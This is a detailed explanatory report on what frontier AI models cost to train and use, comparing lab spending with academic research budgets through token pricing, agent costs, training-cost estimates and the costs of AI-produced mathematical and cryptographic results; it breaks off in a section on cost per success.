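# The cost of frontier AI models and the gap between well-funded labs and academic research groups

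## What does access to a frontier AI model consist of?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026. The companies that build these models, called frontier labs, also sell access to them, including to university scientists. Building a frontier model costs far more than any university can spend. Using one can cost from a few cents to millions of dollars, depending on the job. People use "the cost of frontier AI" to mean both the cost of building models and the cost of using them, which makes it hard to say whether academic researchers can afford it.

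### Training, inference and compute

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets the parameters. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and after each batch of predictions a program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. Post-training follows, and one common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software or human graders score the attempts, and a program adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. Each such computation is called a training run. Labs carry out many experimental runs before the final run, which produces the version they release.

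Inference means running the finished model to get answers. The developer pays for training before anyone can use the model, and each use then adds an inference cost.

Frontier AI models need compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which researchers measure in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or money. Labs own and rent chips of several makes and generations, so the number of chips is a poor measure of their compute. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, from a research group that tracks the industry, therefore converts each lab's chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same performance. A lab uses its chips for research, training and serving paying customers, so its total spending does not show what any one model cost.

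### Tokens and prices

Providers count text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI charges separately for input tokens (the text the customer sends), cached input tokens (text the provider has already processed and stored for reuse) and output tokens. Customers who call a model from their own software connect through an application programming interface (API) and pay the API price, which is set per million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for its lighter GPT-6.2 Sol.

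A 12,000-word paper is about 16,000 tokens, which cost about 13 cents as input at Fable's rates. A 750-word report on it adds 1,000 tokens of output and 4 cents. The real bill would usually be higher, because current models write out long reasoning before they answer and providers charge for it as output. Customers can set how much reasoning they want. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had GPT-6.2 Astra draw a pelican on a bicycle at several of these settings. The drawing cost about 12 cents at "high" effort and 89 cents at "max".

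Most individuals instead pay a flat monthly subscription with a cap on use. *AI and Cloud Costs* (Patadia, 2026) gave $20 and $200 as the familiar prices in June. OpenAI opened GPT-6.2 Astra to subscribers on its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans on the day of its release (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). A doctoral student can therefore use one of the best models on sale for reading, drafting and modest programming for about $20 a month.

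### Agents, and why the bill multiplies

A single question and answer rarely solves a hard scientific problem, so people increasingly give such problems to agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as running a program or searching the literature. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the transcript, and the model processes the longer transcript to choose its next action.

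This loop is expensive because the model has to process the earlier text again at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens and the agent takes *n* steps, the total input is *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which grows with the square of the number of steps. An agent that takes 200 steps of 2,000 tokens each ends with a transcript of only 400,000 tokens, but the model has processed 40.2 million along the way. At $8 per million, that is about $320 for input alone. If the earlier text is cached, at the $0.40 per million that Willison gives for GPT-6.2 Astra's cached input, the same input costs about $19. The price of a long agent run therefore depends heavily on technical details that are not reflected in the published input and output prices.

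One agent on an ordinary job is still affordable. Patadia paid $54 for the older GPT-5.5 to correct programming errors across 50 files over an afternoon. But agents can run in parallel and around the clock, and the bill is roughly the number of agents times the hours they run times the hourly cost per agent. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, or even more than a thousand, on work that lasts for days.

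Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran 100 coding agents for 30 days and used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. The $1.3 million bill works out to $13,000 per agent. Requests averaged nearly 80,000 tokens, which fits the pattern of agents repeatedly sending long transcripts to the model. He had chosen a faster, more expensive service mode; without it, the month would have cost around $300,000. OpenAI covered the bill as a research investment, whereas an academic with the same idea would have had to find the money first.

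### Four levels of access

Subscriptions and API calls only let a customer use a released model. The parameters stay on the provider's machines, and the provider sets the terms. For instance, Anthropic's safeguards send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, so a biologist who pays for Fable 5.2 may get some answers from an older model. Life scientists can apply to a verification programme for fuller access. Customers can also lose access entirely, as Anthropic's did temporarily with the earlier Fable 5.

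Some developers publish their models' parameters, also called weights. Anyone can then download such an open-weight model and run it on hardware they control, and no provider can alter or withdraw it. A leading example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its weights went online in early November, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download is free, but the model is hard to run because all 2.8 trillion parameters must fit in the chips' memory. It uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

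Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, a model of the same size, and the hardware guides for K3 show how high that minimum is. The cloud company Spheron puts the K3 files at 1,561 gigabytes, about 25 gigabytes more than a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can load. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight of the larger B300 chips or eight comparable chips from AMD. In November, Spheron was renting out eight B300s at $53.92 an hour, or about $470,000 a year, on terms that let it take the machine back at short notice. A second cloud company, Hyperstack, describes a setup with 32 of the older H100s at $64 an hour. These figures come from vendors' guides that advertise their own services, but they roughly agree.

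A group that only wants answers from K3.1 Pro can get them more cheaply through Moonshot's API, which costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Ignoring input, the rented machine would have to produce about 1,500 tokens per second around the clock to beat that price, and few research groups need that much output. They are more likely to run a model themselves because their data is confidential, they want to study the parameters, or they need a version that will be the same next year. Shared facilities can spread the expense. For example, *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* gives users of the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer instructions for running an older Kimi model with about a third as many parameters.

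Training a model, or substantially retraining one, gives a group control over what the model can do. It also needs several times the memory of inference, because the machines must store the current correction to each parameter and usually a running record of earlier ones. K3.1 Pro is a product of retraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, by reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The company did not repeat the pretraining, but it had to rework its training software, its scheduling and the isolated environments in which the model practises, so the expense went well beyond chips. According to the forum post, Moonshot also removed cybersecurity data from an intermediate stage of training, and so probably did more than add reinforcement learning to the finished K3. University groups retrain models too, but typically far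 smaller ones, such as models with a few billion parameters, which fit on a single machine.

Last, a lab may have an unreleased model that it uses only internally. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They ran on an internal OpenAI model that outsiders could not buy access to. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) called this model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, then the company's best product.

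Academic groups cannot buy access to unreleased models, even when they could afford to run them. In the summer, OpenAI set an internal version of Astra to work on mathematical problems that had seen no progress for a decade or more. It reported ten solutions, each for less than $2,000 at the token prices of a model already on sale, as Willison (2026) relates in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Many mathematics departments could have found $2,000, but the internal model was not for sale. GPT-6 Astra had a public price within six weeks, but by then OpenAI was already working with something stronger. There are also intermediate cases. For example, Anthropic offers the advanced cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.2, a close relative of Fable 5.2, only to applicants it has vetted.

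A fixed sum makes the differences easier to see. The table takes $100,000, at the prices given above.

| Kind of access | What the money pays for | What $100,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Using a released model | Tokens, or a monthly fee | 2.5 billion output tokens from Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Running an open-weight model | Machine time, whether or not anyone is using it | About 77 days of a machine that can hold Kimi K3 |
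| Training or retraining | Machine time on a larger scale, data and engineers | The same 77 days, on a machine too small to retrain all of K3's parameters |
| Using an unreleased model | Nothing is for sale | Nothing |

A university can thus have good access in one row and none in another, so two people can disagree about whether academics "have access to frontier AI" and both be right. A $200 subscription may be enough for a mathematician, but it doesn't help a researcher find out how a different choice of training data would have changed a frontier model.

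### The lab and the research group

This report compares two kinds of organisation. One is the frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which trains its own models, sells access to them and uses them in its own research. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, or $100,000 about every 80 seconds. Much of that spending serves customers, but a lab that already has the chips can use some of them on a scientific problem for a week without applying to anyone outside, and it pays the cost of running the model rather than the list price.

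The other is an academic group, with one professor and a few doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, funded by grants. Grants run for a few years and are awarded for a stated purpose, and most of the money goes on people. If the group gets a computing bill it didn't plan for in the application, it has to take the money from something else, quite possibly a salary. The group may also have a share of a university cluster or time at a national computing centre, but it usually has to queue for them.

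Models on general sale can take researchers to the front of a field. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, spent almost a year on problems related to Navier–Stokes with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that they used Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that anyone could buy. They reached a breakthrough in August, and OpenAI has acknowledged their priority on one of the problems, the forced Euler problem. Because Alpöge works for a lab, however, the case does not quite show what a university can do unaided.

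The size of the gap therefore depends on which kind of access a piece of research needs, and it has to be calculated in dollars, chips and years of a group's budget. How the gap affects the checking of scientific results is a separate question, because outsiders may be able to verify a result easily even if they could never afford or obtain the model that produced it. If some discoveries do require something only a well-funded lab has, it also matters whether the ability to make them is becoming concentrated in a few companies or whether everyone else gains it some months later.

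## What does it cost to train a frontier model?

Labs seldom publish the cost of a training run, so most available figures are outsiders' estimates. These vary enormously, mainly because they include different costs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, and that the hardware used for it cost $800 million to buy. The lower figure is right for a company that already owns the hardware and will use it again, while a newcomer would have to raise something closer to the higher one.

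### Three ways to count

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University estimated the cost of frontier models in three ways. The amortised cost is the value the hardware loses during the training run, plus electricity. The rental cost is the number of chip-hours times a cloud company's hourly price. The full development cost also includes experiments, failed attempts and the pay of researchers and engineers.

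Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 38% a year, so a chip worth $100 today is worth about $72 a year from now. For the length of a typical run, they simplified this to a steady loss at a rate of 32.2% a year:

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322 + energy

A year has 8,760 hours, so the term in brackets converts chip-hours into chip-years. The value per chip includes a share of its server and of the network that links the servers.

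BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, is a good example because its developers published unusually full records. An international group of researchers trained it on a French public supercomputer in 2022. The final run took 1,161,261 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, or about four months on 384 chips.

An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network gives about $30,600 per chip. By March 2022, when training began, the chips had been available for about 19 months, and under the depreciation rule each was worth $18,400. The run used 132.6 chip-years, so the hardware cost is 18,400 × 132.6 × 0.322, or about $790,000.

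Cottier and colleagues assumed that the hardware draws 75% of its rated power on average, and they added 25% for cooling and power distribution. On those assumptions, if each chip and its share of the server are rated at 0.8 kilowatts, the electricity costs $70,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. This brings the total to about $860,000, between their paper's rounded figures of $800,000 and $900,000. Buying the 384 chips new, with servers and network, would have cost nearly $12 million.

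### Why the rental method gives about twice as much

For the same BLOOM run, Cottier and colleagues estimated a rental cost of $1.99 million. Across all the models they studied, the rental method gave about twice the amortised figure on average. Their main explanation is that leading developers pay less than the public price because they own their chips or negotiate private deals. They had already allowed for some discount by using three-year commitment prices, since the quotes they requested from cloud companies could be well below the list price.

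The two methods also include different costs. A cloud company's price has to cover the building, its staff, maintenance, loan interest, hours when nobody rents the chips, and a profit. The amortised method leaves out all of these, and together they are large. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that servers make up only 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, though the other 40% includes networking and energy, which the amortised method does count.

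Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against a developer's own accounts in only two cases. BLOOM's grant and energy records imply that its final run cost about $1.2 million, which is between the amortised and rental estimates. According to Meta's logbook, OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, cost $1.98 million, compared with a rental estimate of $1.5 million and an amortised estimate of $700,000. The amortised estimate was too low in both cases. Cottier and colleagues still recommend the amortised method for frontier models. They argue that very large buyers get better terms than these two projects did, which is plausible but can't be tested with these two cases.

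An academic group repeating a lab's training run would have to rent hardware at near the market price or buy it. The amortised cost would not apply, because the group has no cluster to depreciate. The purchase price has also grown far beyond the $800 million that GPT-4's hardware cost. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, although a lab would use such a site for many jobs over several years.

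### Staff, and the growth of 2.4 times a year

Cottier and colleagues worked out the full development cost for only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. To calculate staff costs, they counted the contributors each developer listed, guessed how much of their time each gave, and multiplied by typical pay at AI companies, about $330,000 a year including shares. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. The staff figures are uncertain because, for three of the models, the assumed share of a contributor's time ranged from 5% to 80%.

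The paper's best-known result is that the amortised cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Cottier and colleagues based this estimate on 41 models from 2015 to 2023 that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. The factor was 2.5 when they calculated costs from rental prices, and about 3 when they excluded the models that Google trained on its own chips, whose cost outsiders have to guess.

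The growth rate is more reliable than the cost estimates for individual models. If the rental method doubles every estimate, the growth rate stays the same. An amortised estimate for a single model has a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times its central value, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4 and concluded that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027, and possibly sooner. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year.

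### The final run is a minority of the bill

Before the final run, a lab trains many smaller models to find out which architecture, data and training settings work. It also uses existing models to write synthetic data, which is text and exercises for the next model to learn from. Some runs fail, and some produce models that the lab never releases.

Evidence from older models gives an idea of how much compute development adds to the final training run. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 added at least 14% to the compute of the main run, not counting any failures. In the BLOOM project, smaller models took about 63% of the compute. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. Based on these cases, Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. Applying the median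 raises the hardware cost of GPT-4 from about $40 million to $90 million.

Newer evidence suggests a much higher multiple for a whole company. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on research and development (R&D) compute. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu divided the number of arithmetic operations used to train each released model by the chips' probable speed, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

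| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share of the final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion (estimate) | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million (disclosed) | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million (disclosed) | 12.3% |

These shares imply that total R&D compute cost about 10 times as much as the final runs at OpenAI, 8 times at Z.ai and 4 times at MiniMax. All three multiples exceed the range in the 2024 paper. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Cottier and colleagues tried to measure the compute that went into one model, whereas a company's R&D budget also covers basic research and unsuccessful projects. But labs still have to pay for that work, and they can't know in advance which parts they could have skipped.

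The percentages are less precise than they look. One video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost MiniMax anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and without the Hailuo models MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The estimates also depend on how fast the chips ran. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give chip utilisation as 5% to 20% of peak speed in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, and halving the utilisation doubles the estimated cost of that stage. They also measured spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of useful computation is probably larger than its share of spending.

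Even so, only a large error would turn any of these shares into a majority. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a developer that learns the answer from others can build a similar model for much less. It can read published papers or train on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges. Because followers can learn from others, Denain and Wu expected them to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle whether it holds.

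### What cheap-training claims leave out

The most famous low figure comes from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", published in December 2024, gives the cost of training V3 as $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many readers took the figure as proof that American labs were wasting money.

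DeepSeek's report that pretraining V3 took 2.66 million chip-hours is credible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish them in the reported chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at about 35% of their peak 16-bit speed. That is at the top of the range Denain and Wu assumed for pretraining on the same chips, but DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, which makes that speed easier to reach.

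But the $5.576 million covers only the final run, estimated by the rental method. DeepSeek stated in the same report that it excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips, which the run used for about two months. If final runs made up the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax or Z.ai, the total would have been $25 million to $45 million. This range is only an illustration, since DeepSeek's actual share could be quite different. The company later reported a cost of $294,000 for the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into its reasoning model R1, which excludes the cost of training V3.

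The fair comparison for DeepSeek V3's cost is therefore GPT-4's $40 million, or about twice that at rental prices, not a lab's annual budget. V3 is still remarkably cheap by that measure. DeepSeek showed that a team with good engineers who already know the method can train a strong model for a few million dollars, but not that anyone could have discovered the method for that price.

### What whole labs spend

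A lab's total spending is easier to establish than the cost of a single training run, because companies that want investors' money have to publish accounts. In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it added its third-quarter results on November 2. The evidence on OpenAI's spending comes from testimony, leaks and press reports.

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, compute in 2025 | $16 billion | Press reports |
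| OpenAI, compute in 2026 | About $50 billion | Company plan, from its president's testimony |
| OpenAI, compute up to 2030 | About $750 billion | Company forecast, from press reports |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, January to June 2026 | $8.9 billion | Securities filing |
| Anthropic, compute, July to September 2026 | About $9.8 billion | Securities filing, as 58% of revenue |
| Anthropic, signed commitments | $895.4 billion | Securities filing |

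The $50 billion is what OpenAI planned to spend, according to its president, Greg Brockman, whose figure is reported in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The final amount could be higher or lower. The $16 billion for 2025 has some independent support. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of that year. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this capacity, and got a broadly similar number by dividing the reported spending by plausible rental prices. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 also support this figure. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, though these payments may have covered other things too.

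OpenAI's longer-term forecast is about $750 billion by 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion, according to *IPO前的军备竞赛*, a Chinese article by 龙 that relays reporting by The Information.

Anthropic's spending has grown even faster than OpenAI's, fourfold a year compared with threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending that much about every four days. Spending also rose steeply within 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first two quarters, so the first must have come to about $3.3 billion. The third-quarter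 figure in the table is calculated from the 58% of revenue that Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, took from the amended filing.

Part of that last jump reflects higher prices rather than more chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of the quarter's total. The company said this compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Even one of the world's largest buyers pays a premium to rent at short notice, and most academic groups would have to rent the same way.

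The $895.4 billion is the sum of the purchases and leases Anthropic has committed to, "substantially all" of them for compute and infrastructure, with payments spread over about two decades. About $448 billion falls due before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). That averages more than $100 billion a year, compared with an annual rate of about $39 billion in the third quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside the $895.4 billion.

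The money committed in such contracts may not all be spent. 龙 notes that either side can cancel Anthropic's agreement with the rocket and AI company SpaceX at 90 days' notice, and that data centres often run into trouble with sites, permits and grid connections. Anthropic also needs its revenue to keep growing to meet the payments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, links the commitments to the company's wish to replace its expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

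Only part of these totals is spent on building models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. For the same year, Epoch AI used press reports that Anthropic had projected spending $4.1 billion on training models and about $2.7 billion on inference, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion.

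Google DeepMind's compute is even harder to estimate because Google also uses its chips for many other purposes, and Epoch AI doesn't know how it divides them. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.3 million to 2.2 million for OpenAI, which has disclosed its power capacity.

### Did the trend hold?

The direct evidence ends in early 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, but noted that it had limited data on closed models after early 2025. It also estimated that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Dividing the growth in compute by the improvement in chips implies that training costs grow by a factor of about three to four each year. That is higher than the 2.4 Cottier and colleagues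 estimated in 2024, and above the top of their confidence interval, but their estimate also covered game-playing and image systems.

OpenAI's estimated training spending in 2024 is consistent with the cost trend if GPT-4.5 took most of the money. The trend starts from an amortised cost of $40 million for GPT-4 and grows by 2.4 times a year, which implies about $230 million for the most expensive run two years later, or about $460 million at rental prices. Denain and Wu estimate that all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, including the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.

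The same reasoning gives only a rough estimate for 2026. If OpenAI spends $50 billion, puts half of it into R&D as in 2025, and devotes a tenth of that half to final runs as in 2024, its final runs will cost about $2.5 billion. Using MiniMax's share raises the total to $5.7 billion. OpenAI has released several models this year, and some may share the same pretraining, so either total could include a single run of $1 billion or more. The forecast of a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027 therefore looks about right, and possibly too cautious, but that assessment rests on budgets and assumed shares, not on a measured run.

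## What does it cost to produce a scientific result with a frontier model?

Once a lab has trained a model, the cost of a result is the cost of the inference used to find it. In 2026, that ranged from a few hundred dollars to several million. The table lists prominent results from the year that have some public measure of effort, plus a famous one without any.

| Result | Reported effort | Cost |
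|---|---|---|
| Nine open Erdős problems (Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus) | 353 problems tried | A few hundred dollars per problem |
| Attack on the HAWK signature scheme (Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview) | 60 hours | About $100,000 |
| Attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher (the same model) | 1 billion output tokens | About $100,000 |
| Ten results in mathematics and computer science (internal version of OpenAI's Astra) | Not given | About $2,000 for all ten |
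| New bound on the zeros of the zeta function (unreleased version of Claude) | 31 million output tokens | About $1,200 at Fable 5.2's output price |
| Navier–Stokes (unreleased OpenAI model) | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours, 130 billion output tokens | $6.5 million at $50 per million tokens |
| 372 problems solved or advanced (unreleased OpenAI model) | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result |
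| Riemann hypothesis (Claude, with Levent Alpöge) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The amounts are not strictly comparable because some are a lab's own estimates at API prices, others are converted from tokens or hours, and most exclude failed attempts.

### From $200 to $100,000

For its ten results of August, OpenAI gave $2,000 as the cost of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", or about $200 per result. Willison (2026) instead took the $2,000 as the cost of each result.

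The $2,000 total is low partly because OpenAI priced the tokens at the rates of Sol, its lighter model. At Astra's rates, which are now four times as high, the tokens would have cost about $8,000, or $800 per result. The $2,000 also covers only the search for solutions, not the later work, in which people wrote the manuscripts with the model's help and the model translated each argument into a formal proof.

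The October results were similarly cheap. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium subscription. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI did not give a dollar figure for the three hours. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimated that they would use 1 million to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000, but stressed that both ranges are rough.

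At least one of the October results probably cost far more. It is a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI says the proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more than three hours of compute.

An earlier result on the same function shows how little a surprising advance can cost. Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which holds that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. The attempt failed, but the model raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026) gives the token count in its title. At Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million, those tokens would cost $1,240.

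Anthropic's work on cryptography cost far more. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard. Several agents worked on the attack together for about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. API usage cost about $100,000, or nearly $1,700 an hour.

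The other attack targets a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that has been reduced from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attacks and also cost about $100,000 to produce. Neither attack threatens systems in use.

A $100,000 bill is not unusual for a frontier lab. *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (Kelly, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 worth of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000. At that rate, the heaviest users go through $100,000 worth of tokens, roughly what the HAWK attack used, in about two weeks of ordinary work.

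### The Navier–Stokes bill

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI began working on it on September 1, 2026, after hearing a rumour that two of the seven problems had been solved. The origin of OpenAI's work was later disputed.

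OpenAI put groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems, a few other important ones, and a set it considered easier. For Navier–Stokes, it gave some groups the versions of the problem that require proving the flow stays smooth, and others the versions that require disproving it. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on one of the easier problems, which was whether the flow stays smooth in a fluid without viscosity, as described by the Euler equations. They found that the smoothness can break down.

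This convinced OpenAI that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. It moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler result, and later used its coding agent Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and the formal proof took another 17 hours.

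The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens in the course of solving Navier–Stokes, and about 300 billion across all the problems they tried. The internal model had no price, so Willison (2026) used the public price of GPT-6 Astra and got $15 million for the 300 billion tokens. That implies a price of $50 per million:

- Navier–Stokes alone: 130,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $6.5 million
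- All problems tried: 300,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $15 million

The remaining $8.5 million went on the other problems. OpenAI's announcement mentions only one other solution from the effort, for the Euler equations. Whether the Navier–Stokes solution cost $6.5 million or $15 million depends on whether the searches that found nothing are included. OpenAI could not have known beforehand which problem it would solve, so the higher figure is a better guide to what it had to be willing to spend.

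Company representatives told reporters on September 8 that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. The figure matches Willison's calculation exactly, so it probably covers only the output tokens for all the problems.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". This is compatible with a customer price of $15 million, because OpenAI pays for chips and electricity but does not charge itself a margin. OpenAI's own cost is not public, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough comparison. Anthropic's compute costs, including research and training, were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, so serving customers must have cost it less than 58 cents per dollar of sales. If the same held for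 OpenAI, the whole effort cost it less than $8.7 million, and Navier–Stokes alone less than $3.8 million.

AInauten's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* gives a much higher estimate of more than $40 million for the 130 billion tokens. The article gives no basis for this estimate, which works out to over $300 per million tokens, six times the price of GPT-6 Astra.

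The bill was large because there were 10,000 agents. They used 130 billion tokens in total, an average of 13 million each, or $650. That is within the range Leech and colleagues give for an average October result. Solving Navier–Stokes therefore took roughly as many tokens as 10,000 of the October attempts, but unlike in those attempts, the agents could exchange ideas and build on one another's work. If every agent had run for the full 88 hours, their combined running time would have been about 100 years.

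The Euler result must have been much cheaper, although OpenAI gives no token count for it. It took nearly 100 agents 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. If the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents ran for the full 88 hours, each agent-hour cost about $7. If most of them joined only for the last 38 hours, after the Euler result, each cost about $17. At those rates, the Euler result cost between $37,000 and $86,000. This rough estimate is much closer to the cost of the HAWK attack than to that of Navier–Stokes.

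### Cost per success

A researcher who wants to solve an open problem has to pay for failed attempts as well. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, it takes 1/*p* attempts on average to get one success, so:

expected cost per success = *c* ÷ *p*

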